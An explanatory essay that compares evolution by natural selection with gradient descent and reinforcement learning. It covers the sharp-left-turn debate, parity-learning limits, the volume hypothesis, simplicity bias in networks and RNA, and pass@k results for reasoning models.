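The program needs about 80,000 trials to make as much progress as one gradient step when the model has a billion weights, and about 2.5 million when it has a trillion. A gradient takes only about three times as much computation as a single trial. The calculation assumes an even slope. On a curved one, the random search does worse because the sideways part of each change can undo earlier gains.

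The gap between gradient descent and evolution is much narrower for small networks, which fits Grimmer's remark that evolved networks have performed comparably to networks trained by gradient descent in some tests. At the size of a language model, mutation and selection would take far too much computation to be practical. Gradient descent may therefore reach designs that natural selection could not have reached in the same number of trials, though it loses this advantage where no gradient can be computed.

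#### A small genome and billions of weights

The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying two bits, for a total of about 750 million bytes. That is about one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion connections. Byrnes concludes that the genome can't contain much of what an adult knows, so people must learn nearly all of it.

Byrnes later conceded in a correction that the number of connections doesn't directly measure how much a brain stores, since a perfectly regular grid of connections would store nothing, but still thinks the conclusion holds on very cautious assumptions. A network with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB, more than two thousand times as much as the genome. In size, the weights resemble the connections in a brain, and the comparatively short training code resembles the genome.

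Not everyone agrees that evolution mainly designed a general learning method. Byrnes, answering a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), said that this is mostly what evolution does, but added that another school of thought, which includes the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, gives lifetime learning less weight. If much of human thinking depends on specialised abilities built into the genome, then evolution produced more of human ability directly, and an engineer with a simple learning method has more left to find.

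#### One result per lifetime

Natural selection gets very little information from each organism. An animal may make millions of good and bad decisions, but selection acts only on how long it survived and how many offspring it left.

A language model gets a separate score for each word it tries to predict. A batch may contain millions of words, and the training program works out how every weight contributed to every error. This is much more like the continual feedback a brain gets than like natural selection. Separate scores make it easier to improve many abilities at once, because a mistake in arithmetic and a mistake in French affect the weights separately, whereas natural selection combines the effects of all abilities into a single count of offspring.

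#### Limits on serial computation

Evolution and gradient descent also favour different kinds of solution. In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, an online exchange about how useful the comparison is, one participant notes that a mutation can set off a process with ten million sequential steps if the body can supply the energy, and that the length of the process doesn't make the mutation less likely. A network has a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3), each of which does one stage of the work, so gradient descent can find only solutions that fit into that many stages. It therefore favours many short calculations run in parallel. The participant concludes that intuitions about the kind of solution evolution finds don't carry over to networks.

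The limit applies separately to each word a model produces. When the model writes out its reasoning, each new word becomes part of the input for the next, so a 96-layer model that writes a thousand words before answering has gone through 96,000 layers in sequence. However, much of what it carries forward has to pass through the words it writes.

Byrnes raises a related limit. A network must sort a list with the matrix multiplications that its design provides, which is far slower than running an ordinary sorting program. Byrnes thinks an intelligence that a search found inside a network could therefore run orders of magnitude more slowly than one that people designed. Models that can write and run ordinary programs avoid some of this slowdown. The limit means a model may need more computation to use an ability, but it doesn't prevent training from finding that ability.

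### Culture and the loss of learning at death

Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. Over the last 100,000 years, people went from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons with much the same brains. Some AI researchers expect a similar jump in AI, which they call a sharp left turn. They argue that natural selection slowly built brains that could then gain abilities much faster than selection could provide them, and that gradient descent might likewise produce something inside a model that learns faster than gradient descent does.

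Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the jump in human capabilities had a specific cause which AI training lacks. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits only the genome, which selection changes slightly. Humans avoided some of this loss by teaching one another, which let knowledge accumulate across generations.

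The essay, which also appeared as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, includes a rough estimate of the difference this made. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.3 billion updates

while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. The estimate treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative. Pope thinks this is generous to selection, but nobody has a good way to measure either.

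AI companies use most of their computation to train one large model, and they keep its weights. They don't wastefully run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then slightly adjust the code. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total on tuning GPT-4's design as on the final training run. Researchers have tried methods in which an outer search adjusts an inner learner. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learning as on the outer search, but later work achieved about the same performance with almost no inner learning.

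Companies usually train each new model from scratch, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. But little is lost, because each model uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering that computation would give nothing like the human jump.

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they gather useful new data for themselves. Because these processes would differ from the one in human history, Pope concludes that there is no reason to cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop.

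#### Replies to Pope

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that this goes too far. If human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably have taken that as evidence that AI would develop gradually too. The sudden rise that did happen must therefore be some evidence against gradual AI development. This is correct, but the evidence weakens as we better understand what caused the rise and become more confident that the cause is absent from AI.

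Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble culture. AI systems that improve the training of other AI systems are like people who work out better ways to teach, and those that collect data for their successors are like people who write textbooks. If many copies of a model could do research as well as people and much faster, progress might accelerate by orders of magnitude. Pope expects a smaller jump because AI training wastes less learning than our ancestors did before culture. That rebuts the claim that the same thing will happen again, but it doesn't limit what faster research could do.

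The history behind Pope's argument is also uncertain. Many young animals learn by copying their parents, so some learning passed between generations long before humans existed, and nobody knows exactly why humans gained so much more from it. Language, fire and cooperation in large groups may all have contributed. Pope's conclusion depends on understanding the cause well enough to say that AI training lacks it, but the cause is hard to establish because so little evidence remains.

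Byrnes raised a different objection in response to Pope. According to Mowshowitz, he pointed out that humans can learn autonomously, and so can AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, but the language models of the time could not. Byrnes developed the point in January 2025, arguing that passing on ideas isn't enough for progress, because people also have to judge which ideas are good and build on those. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside.

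On this account, the human rise depended on a loop of proposing ideas, judging them and keeping the good ones, while AI had improved mainly because people gave it more data, larger networks and better training methods. Byrnes thought that the public models of early 2025 had no good way to correct their permanent knowledge when they found a mistake, so the AI counterpart of the human rise might be still to come. Pope's argument doesn't rule this out, because it is mostly about how ideas are passed on.

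Byrnes nevertheless agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training. The objection relies on what people learned to do with their brains, not on how those brains evolved. If most of the rise in human ability came after the brain had reached its present form, natural selection's search accounts for less of that ability than the argument from evolution suggests. Natural selection produced a brain that could take part in culture, and people developed much of their remaining ability through culture over thousands of generations.

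### What human text supplies

Language models begin with the results of that cultural search. Byrnes observes that early humans gained nothing by sharing ideas if no one was listening, and nothing by being able to absorb ideas if no one was sharing any. People who train AI don't have this problem, because they can train it on the ideas of an existing culture.

The training text contains arguments, worked solutions, corrections and computer programs as well as facts, so a network can learn how people solve problems as well as what they concluded. The text probably also supplies stepping stones, because a network can reduce its error a little by learning which words are common, more by learning grammar, and still more by learning facts and following an argument. In Avida, researchers had to choose which simpler functions to reward, whereas the people who wrote the training text provided a graded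 series of tasks without meaning to.

The text is also the standard for measuring success. In Elmore's description, the training program checks a network's performance against data from human minds. Natural selection, which Elmore presents as a similar search, had no examples of intelligent behaviour to compare organisms with.

Someone who knows English could finish the phrase in Dawkins's combination lock once enough letters were in place, because "LIKE A WEAS" has only one likely ending. Their speed wouldn't show how long the lock would take someone who knew no English. Similarly, a language model's success with human text is weak evidence that a search without such text would find intelligence with little computation. The computation used in training doesn't include the evolution and cultural development that produced the people who wrote the text.

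People depend on culture too, and no child works out arithmetic or writing alone. If the question is whether a model is intelligent, it therefore seems unfair to discount its abilities because it learned from others. This point also fits the comparison between training and a human lifetime. It doesn't support the claim that search finds intelligence easily, because the child's brain and the child's teachers are both products of earlier searches.

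Training is a loose match even for childhood learning, because models need far more text. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 70 years would read about three billion words. Current models train on trillions, and each trillion is more than 300 such lifetimes of reading. Either gradient descent learns less from each word than a brain does, or the brain starts with useful structure that the network has to acquire from its data. In the second case, text partly replaces something that evolution built into the genome.

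AlphaZero shows that a search can reach great ability without human examples. But the rules of chess determine exactly who won each game, and AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed. Few subjects have such a reliable score. For most of what people do, nobody has shown that a network could become capable without learning from people first.

This hardly matters to a company deciding what to build, because the text exists and gradient descent can use it. It matters more for abilities that go beyond anything people have written. For those, the text can supply parts and methods but no examples of the finished ability. Whether training succeeds then depends on how far a model can get by combining what it has learned, and on whether some reward can train it to do the rest.

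### Testing the models instead

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct tests of trained models are now better evidence about AI than evolution is. The essay is mainly about the goals of AI systems, but the objection applies equally to their capabilities. It compares evolution to the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people. That fact helps in estimating the casualties of the next war, but it would be absurd to rely on it for a war already under way, when even poor reports from that war would be better evidence. Likewise, evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, when there were no capable AI systems to examine.

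The essay adds that evolution produces a type of organism, while a training run produces a particular model. A genome doesn't settle what an individual will know or be able to do as an adult. Researchers can examine a trained model, give it new problems and compare it with versions from earlier in training. This evidence is a much better guide to what today's training methods can achieve with today's data than any comparison with natural selection.

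Participants in the exchange *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* disagree about whether the comparison is still useful. One lists facts about machine learning that someone could have guessed from the comparison. Networks can fit their training data too closely, as species can become too specialised for one habitat. They lose abilities they are no longer trained on, as cave animals lose their sight. Training against deliberate attacks makes them more robust but often worse at everything else, as antibiotic-resistant bacteria tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when there are no antibiotics.

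Another participant replies that such parallels are easy to find afterwards, and that anyone who knows a little about deep learning can do better without them. They think brains are a more useful comparison because brains inspired actual techniques, such as a network design for recognising images, whereas evolution had inspired none that they knew of. This is a fair way to judge which comparison helps engineers. But a comparison that is useless for designing networks can still show something about searches in general, such as that they can get stuck when no available change improves the score.

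Tests are also limited, because they show what existing models can do, while forecasts concern models that nobody has trained yet, perhaps with methods that nobody has invented. A forecaster can extend recent trends, but trends don't show whether reaching some ability requires crossing a stretch where partial success brings no reward. Evolution provides examples of searches that crossed such stretches and of searches that failed to. These examples are most useful for suggesting experiments to run on networks. For instance, if the mathematics of flat landscapes applies to gradient descent, a network should struggle to learn a task in which getting part of the answer right gives no hint of the rest, even when the solution is short and the network could easily represent it. Researchers can test this prediction by training a network on such a task.

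## Parity and random sampling: what gradient descent finds and misses

The usual task for such an experiment is parity. The network receives a row of bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and must output whether a fixed subset of them contains an odd number of ones. The training data contains only example rows and their correct answers, not which bits belong to the subset. The rule is short and a small network can compute it, so if training fails, the cause is the search.

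In a second kind of experiment, researchers draw networks at random until one fits the training data, then compare it with a network trained on the same data by gradient descent. If both do equally well on new data, the ability to generalize must be common among networks that fit the training data, and less of the trained network's success is due to gradient descent.

### Why a nearly correct guess earns nothing

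Suppose there are three bits, all three belong to the hidden subset, and someone guesses that only the first two count.

| Bits | Correct answer (all three bits) | Guess (first two bits) | Is the guess right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | even | even | yes |
| 001 | odd | even | no |
| 010 | odd | odd | yes |
| 011 | even | odd | no |
| 100 | odd | odd | yes |
| 101 | even | odd | no |
| 110 | even | even | yes |
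| 111 | odd | even | no |

The guess is right whenever the third bit is 0, which is half the time, no better than chance. Every other wrong subset is also right on exactly half the rows, because the bits that are in that subset or the correct one, but not both, contain an odd number of ones in half of all rows. Of the 16 possible subsets of four bits, counting the empty one, the correct one is right on all 16 rows and the other 15 are each right on 8.

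A person with 22 of the 23 letters on Dawkins's lock could tell that they were close, but with parity, a guess that includes 22 of the 23 hidden bits scores no better than one that includes none. The landscape of guesses is flat with a single spike, much like those on which Chatterjee and colleagues proved that search times grow exponentially.

If four of 30 bits count, there are 27,405 possible subsets. Each example rules out about half of those that remain, so around 15 examples are enough to identify the right one. A program can find it quickly by solving simultaneous equations, because parity is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. This stops working if even a small share of the answers are wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers believe no fast method exists for that case, and that several encryption schemes rely on this assumption.

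### Solutions that training doesn't find

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to compute the parity of a random subset of the input bits, usually about half of them. Each network had one hidden layer with ten times as many units as there were input bits. They proved that a network of this size can compute the parity of any subset. Accuracy fell as they added bits, and at around 30 bits the networks were no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

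Gradient descent can find the right subset only if the slopes depend on which subset is right. With d bits there are 2^d subsets, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient across them is at most

G² / 2^d

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At 30 bits, the gradient for one hidden subset typically differs from the average by no more than about G/33,000. To estimate the gradient that precisely, a training program would need a batch of about a billion rows, which is roughly how many different rows of 30 bits there are. The bound holds for every architecture, so extra layers don't solve the problem.

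This is strong evidence that gradient descent can't learn parity, but not quite a proof, as Abbe and Sandon point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020). The gradients on individual examples still carry information about those examples, and a suitable algorithm could use that information to reconstruct the hidden subset. The networks in the experiment showed no sign of doing so.

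Barak and colleagues studied an easier version, in which the hidden subset has only a few bits. They trained 15 network designs on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with hidden subsets of two, three or four bits. For every design and problem, at least one step size led to a solution within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of bits, with a larger exponent for larger subsets.

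It may seem odd that training succeeds at all when partly correct subsets score no better than chance. But a half-trained network doesn't compute the parity of a wrong subset. It computes something vaguer, and that can have a slope. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit that adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take five bits, written as +1 and −1, with two of them hidden and all the weights starting at 1. Averaging over the 32 possible rows gives these slopes:

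- −3/16 for the weight of each hidden bit
- +1/16 for the weight of each of the other three

The first step of gradient descent therefore raises the two right weights and lowers the rest. A single unit can't compute parity, so a network has to combine several, but the slope already shows which bits matter.

But this signal fades quickly as the hidden subset grows. For n bits and a hidden subset of k, the difference between the two slopes is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. With 30 bits, that is about 27,000 examples for a subset of four and 2 × 10^13 for a subset of ten.

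During training, the network's accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think the network doesn't find the solution by luck. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first few tries, yet none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw. Widening the network would speed up a random search by trying more possibilities in parallel, but beyond a certain size it stopped helping. Measurements also showed the weights progressing steadily while accuracy stayed near chance.

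So we should expect training to find some abilities that depend on a few facts in combination, even if getting part of the combination right brings no visible improvement. These abilities may appear suddenly. We should expect training to miss abilities that depend on dozens of facts at once. For example, training a network on pairs of encrypted and ordinary messages is unlikely to teach it to break a good cipher. A language model might still solve parity problems by writing a program that solves simultaneous equations, but it would be using a method it had learned elsewhere, not one that gradient descent had found from the parity examples.

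### Training on the steps

Parity becomes much easier if the network also gets feedback on parts of the answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small images, each containing one sloping line, and asked whether the number of lines sloping a certain way was even or odd. When they gave it only the final answer, training worked for one or two images and failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also gave it the direction of each line, it learned quickly, and they stopped training after 2,500 steps.

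Language models can get similar help from a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written before the answer. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how to compute parity this way. The model first writes the parity of each pair of hidden bits, then combines those results in pairs until only one is left. If training supplies the correct value at every step, the model only has to learn parities of two bits.

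There are about 4 × 10^34 ways to choose 16 bits out of 1,000. Supplying the steps reduces the search to 15 small problems, each with about half a million possible pairs, or fewer than eight million possibilities in all. As with the logic functions in Avida, the target is the same, but each step toward it now earns credit.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested what models learn from such training. Small transformers trained with a chain had perfect accuracy on parity at every length from 8 to 256. When the researchers erased the chain before the model answered, accuracy fell to between 49% and 51%. The models had learned to take the steps but not to compute the answer directly. Other models wrote no chain but received dense supervision, which gave them more to match than the final answer. They solved the problem in 15 of 18 runs, so models don't need to write the steps down if training rewards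 those steps in some other way.

A model may also be able to stop writing the steps once it has learned them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses an example with eight bits, four of them hidden, and two intermediate results that combine to give the answer. Training begins with both results visible, then gradually replaces them with blanks, so the model has to compute them internally. The finished model gives the answer directly, which is hard to achieve by training on answers alone. The order in which a search gets its tasks therefore affects whether it can reach a given network.

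The theory agrees with these experiments, though it is less complete. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a favourable limit on how many examples a transformer needs to learn parity with a chain of thought, and a much worse limit without one. The worse limit doesn't prove that learning parity without a chain is impossible, since a better proof might improve the limit. The paper also describes earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, who showed that the loss landscape is very steep when transformers learn parity directly. It is still a conjecture that harder tasks in general need a chain of thought.

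All these methods require someone to know the steps. In the parity experiments, the researchers knew the hidden subset and could calculate every intermediate result. Worked solutions in a language model's training text help in the same way with many ordinary tasks, but not with abilities that nobody has yet.

### A related limit on evolution

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities natural selection could produce in a reasonable time. In his theory, set out in *Evolvability* (Valiant 2009), an organism responds to its conditions by following a rule, and some ideal rule would serve it best. Mutations produce slightly different rules, and selection compares them only by their average performance over many situations. A type of rule is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal with a number of organisms and generations that grows only polynomially with the size of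 the problem.

Valiant proved that some types of rule are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally likely, and that parity isn't. One evolvable type responds only if every condition on a list holds. The table compares such a rule with parity, using three conditions, as an organism takes more of them into account.

| Conditions the organism uses | Correct when the ideal is "all three hold" | Correct when the ideal is "an odd number hold" |
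|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| One | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Two | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All three | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

For the first rule, each added condition improves the score, and selection can keep it. For parity, nothing improves until the last one.

Vitaly Feldman, another computer scientist, later found exactly which rules are evolvable in Valiant's sense. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* explains that they are the rules a learner could discover if it could only propose a rule and ask how well it performs, without looking at individual examples to work out what went wrong. According to *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011), Feldman also showed that rules that add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold aren't evolvable if the method has to work for every possible distribution of conditions. These rules are far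 more ordinary than parity, so the limit isn't confined to one unusual problem.

Gradient descent gets more feedback than this, because it computes how the error changes with each weight. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a proof that learning from approximate gradients can do no more than a somewhat broader kind of learner, which learns from averages over the examples. That kind can't learn parity either, so evolution and gradient descent have similar difficulty with such tasks.

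The parity result depends on every combination of bits being equally likely. If each bit is instead 1 only a tenth of the time, a guess that leaves out one hidden bit is right 90% of the time, and a guess that leaves out two is right 82% of the time. The rule is the same, but accuracy now improves as a guess includes more of the hidden bits, so search has a slope to follow. Animals rarely meet conditions that are perfectly balanced and independent, so real problems may often be easier than the theory's worst case.

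If evolution can't usually reach abilities like parity, the abilities it did reach were probably of a different kind. This makes it more likely that intelligence developed through changes that each improved fitness somewhat. The selection effect limits this inference, because we would find that intelligence had evolved here even if it had required a wildly improbable leap. The theory also covers only a single rule for responding to conditions, not animals that learn during their lives.

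### Drawing networks until one fits

Networks that compute parity well exist, but gradient descent rarely finds them. On many everyday tasks, by contrast, trained networks do better than one might expect. A large network can fit its training examples in many different ways, and most conceivable ways of labelling new examples would be wrong. Yet training usually produces a network that generalises, meaning that it also works on new data.

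In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested whether gradient descent is responsible for this. They chose every weight at random between −1 and 1, checked whether the network classified all the training images correctly, and started again if it didn't. The networks had more than 10,000 weights and had to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits or small photographs. The training sets contained only 2 to 32 images because larger ones would have taken too long. Random guessing would label 32 images correctly only about once in four billion tries.

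These networks were large enough to get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong, but the randomly drawn ones did about as well on the test images as networks trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't. If so, an architecture would favour solutions that generalise, whatever method found them.

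Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training errors, after adjusting for the scale of the weights. Without this restriction, gradient descent did much better, because it reached lower errors that random draws seldom matched.

### The preference for simple rules

Two studies from physicist Ard Louis's group at Oxford help explain why networks that fit their training data might also generalise. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) examined rules that give a yes or no answer for each of the 128 possible rows of seven bits. There are 2^128 such rules (about 3 × 10^38). If every rule were equally likely, nobody would expect to see the same one twice in a feasible number of draws.

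They drew 100 million random networks and recorded which rule each one computed. Some simple rules turned up again and again. A rule's probability was at most about

2^(−aK + b)

where K measures how long a description the rule needs, and a and b are constants. The number of possible rules doubles with each unit of K, while their maximum probability falls exponentially. The two effects roughly cancelled, so random networks computed simple rules about as often as complex ones, even though complex rules are vastly more numerous.

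Mingard and colleagues then weakened this preference by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, and trained both versions on 64 of the 128 rows. The version with the weaker preference made many more mistakes on the remaining rows when the correct rule was simple, and both versions did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random, with equal probability, from all the rules that fitted the training rows did no better than chance. This is more convincing than a correlation because the researchers changed the preference and the results changed with it.

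The formula is an upper limit, so a simple rule can still be rare. A rule that is simple for a person also isn't always simple for a network. Parity needs only a short description, but Barak and colleagues note that the chance of drawing a network that even roughly resembles a parity of a few bits falls exponentially with the number of bits.

An earlier paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), tested whether training has the same preference. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each of several tasks, such as classifying digits and film reviews. They counted how often training produced each set of answers to the test questions, and compared this with the probability of getting those answers by drawing networks at random until one fitted the training data. The probabilities of different sets ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and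 the most likely sets were nearly the same for training and random sampling. The training method and its settings made smaller differences.

The agreement is impressive, but the researchers couldn't draw enough networks that fit the data to measure the probabilities under random sampling directly. They estimated them with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

### Evidence that the training method matters

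Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment of drawing random networks until one fits, again with at most 32 examples, and found that these networks generalised worse than trained ones. They attributed Chiang and colleagues' earlier result to the choice of initial weights and the way it adjusted for scale. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets, estimated volumes with a technique from physics, and found that typical fitting networks were often as good as trained ones or better.

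Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the number of examples explained the conflict. They studied networks that sort images into ten classes, with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Drawing such networks at random until one fitted hundreds of images was impossible, so they instead ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and penalized returns to combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. The penalty needed to even out the visits shows how many networks have each combination, though some runs took more than three weeks.

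The table gives the test accuracy of the most common kind of network that fitted every training image, for the basic design.

| Images | Number for training | Drawn at random | Trained by gradient descent | Errors of random relative to trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 times |
| | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 times |
| | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 times |
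| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 times |
| | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 times |
| | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 times |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. It does shrink in percentage points, but for the digits, the random networks' error rate fell proportionally less than the trained networks' did, so the last column rises. The clothing images support the conclusion by either measure. Even with 600 examples, training still made a considerable difference, and nobody knows whether the gap would close for networks of ordinary size with continuous weights.

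The theory is divided too. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analysed a simplified case in which networks drawn at random generalise worse as they get wider, so the training method matters. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result on the other side. If a small network can explain the data, then a large network drawn evenly from all those that fit will usually generalise. A small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, and these versions take up far more space than networks that fit the examples by accident. For a small network of width w and depth d inside one of width W and depth D, the share of wrong answers after n examples is at most about

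w × d × W × D / n

apart from constants and logarithms. A large network with ten layers of 1,000 units has about nine million weights. If a network with three layers of ten units can explain the data, the product is only 300,000, so the number of examples needed can be far smaller than the number of weights.

Madhow and Wang's theorem also applies to parity, since a small network can compute it. Given enough examples, most networks that fit them would also compute the parity of new rows correctly. Yet with 30 bits, gradient descent doesn't find a network that does better than chance. So an ability can be very common among the networks that fit the data but too rare among all networks for either random draws or training to find. The sampling experiments measure only how common it is among the networks that fit. They give us reason to expect that once training fits a task with a simple enough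 pattern, the result will usually work on new examples, but we can't predict from them which tasks training will fit.

### Frequent forms in biology

A similar preference affects evolution. Many genomes can produce the same trait, and far more genomes produce some traits than others. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, folds into a shape that depends on which of its letters pair up. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that for strands of 20 letters, 10 orders of magnitude more sequences fold into the most common shape than into the rarest. For strands of 100 letters, the estimated difference is more than 50 orders of magnitude.

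Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, calculated how this affects an evolving population and checked the result with simulations. The time a form takes to first appear in a population depends mainly on the share of possible genomes that produce it. A common form can therefore arise and take over before a fitter but rarer one has appeared.

Suppose mutations produce one form 10,000 times as often as another, but the rarer form has an advantage of 10% and the common one an advantage of only 1%. By Haldane's formula, a single carrier of the rarer form is ten times as likely to start a successful line. The common form still produces 1,000 times as many successful lines, so it will almost certainly spread first. Selection favors the rarer form when both are present, but mutation rarely produces that form in time to compete.

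Natural RNA fits this pattern. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, drawing sequences at random, without selection, predicts very well how often different shapes occur in nature. This suggests that selection mostly worked with the forms that mutation supplied most often, though it could still have determined which sequence an organism has for a given shape, or which of several common shapes it uses. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* found unequal frequencies in all three biophysical systems it examined, including models of how proteins fold and assemble.

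This suggests that AI training will tend to find common ways of earning the reward, even when better ones exist. If a task has both an easy shortcut and a general method that few settings of the weights can carry out, we should expect training to find the shortcut first. A large reward for the general method won't help until the search comes across it, although a gradient that points towards it can make that happen much sooner than random mutation would.

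### Guessing near a trained model

How common an ability is also depends on which part of the search space is sampled. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to all the weights of existing language models and measured how often this improved their scores on tasks such as mathematics and programming. In models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of changes that helped rose steadily with size. Most successful changes improved scores on some tasks and lowered them on others.

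They turned this into a training method that uses no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. This raised the score of a model with three billion weights from 79.8% to 87.1% on a set of school mathematics problems. With equal training compute, the method mostly matched or beat standard ones, though the standard models were usually scored on a single answer rather than a vote.

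Some of the gains were superficial. In one result on the mathematics problems, Gan and Isola attributed 19.0 percentage points to putting correct answers into the required format and 12.3 to solving problems the original model had got wrong. Those 12.3 points are still a large gain for a method that guesses at random.

The same method scored near zero at every size when applied to an untrained network. Pretraining had therefore moved the weights from a region where useful solutions are far too rare to find by guessing to one where they are common. From there, almost any search that keeps what works will find nearby improvements. The gains levelled off as Gan and Isola tried more guesses and larger models, and they suggest that further gains may require leaving this region for places where good solutions are again very hard to find.

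## Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems: new abilities or amplified ones

In subjects where a computer can check answers, such as mathematics and programming, companies usually improve a pretrained model with reinforcement learning rather than by guessing at its weights. The model attempts a problem, an outside test scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Of all the stages of training, this one looks most like selection, because successful attempts become more common.

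Researchers agree that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raises scores, but they disagree about whether the trained model can do anything its base model couldn't, or only does reliably what the base model already did occasionally.

### Sampling, marking and reinforcing

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example eight. Each answer includes the reasoning, and the answers differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
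2. A verifier marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. The training program compares each mark with the marks of the whole group, which gives the answer's advantage.
4. Gradient descent makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

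The advantage is

(mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one has −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although it is the kind the model most needs to learn.

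The gradient in step 4 shows how to make a given answer more likely, but not which untried answer would be better, so the model has to find a better one by chance. If each answer independently has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in k answers is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is one in a hundred, 64 answers give a 47% chance of a success to reinforce. If p is one in a million, that chance falls to 0.0064%, and the model would have to write about 690,000 answers for an even chance of at least one success.

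Practice on easier problems can improve those odds. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 80% of the time. It solves about a third of five-step problems, so it is often rewarded on them, but it solves a 50-step problem only about once in 70,000 tries. If training on the short problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will solve 61% of the long ones. Whether that is a new ability or an amplified one depends partly on definition, because the model could already do every step but almost never finished a long problem.

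### Giving the base model more tries

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or amplifies existing ones. They gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning many tries at each problem and compared their pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. The base models had 7 to 32 billion weights and came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The tests covered programming, reasoning about images, and mathematics ranging from school problems to AIME, a hard American competition.

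The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest Qwen base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, first-try success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Training had concentrated the model's answers on a few approaches that worked, so it tried fewer others. Selection can reduce variety in the same way, because a mutation that spreads through a population displaces the alternatives.

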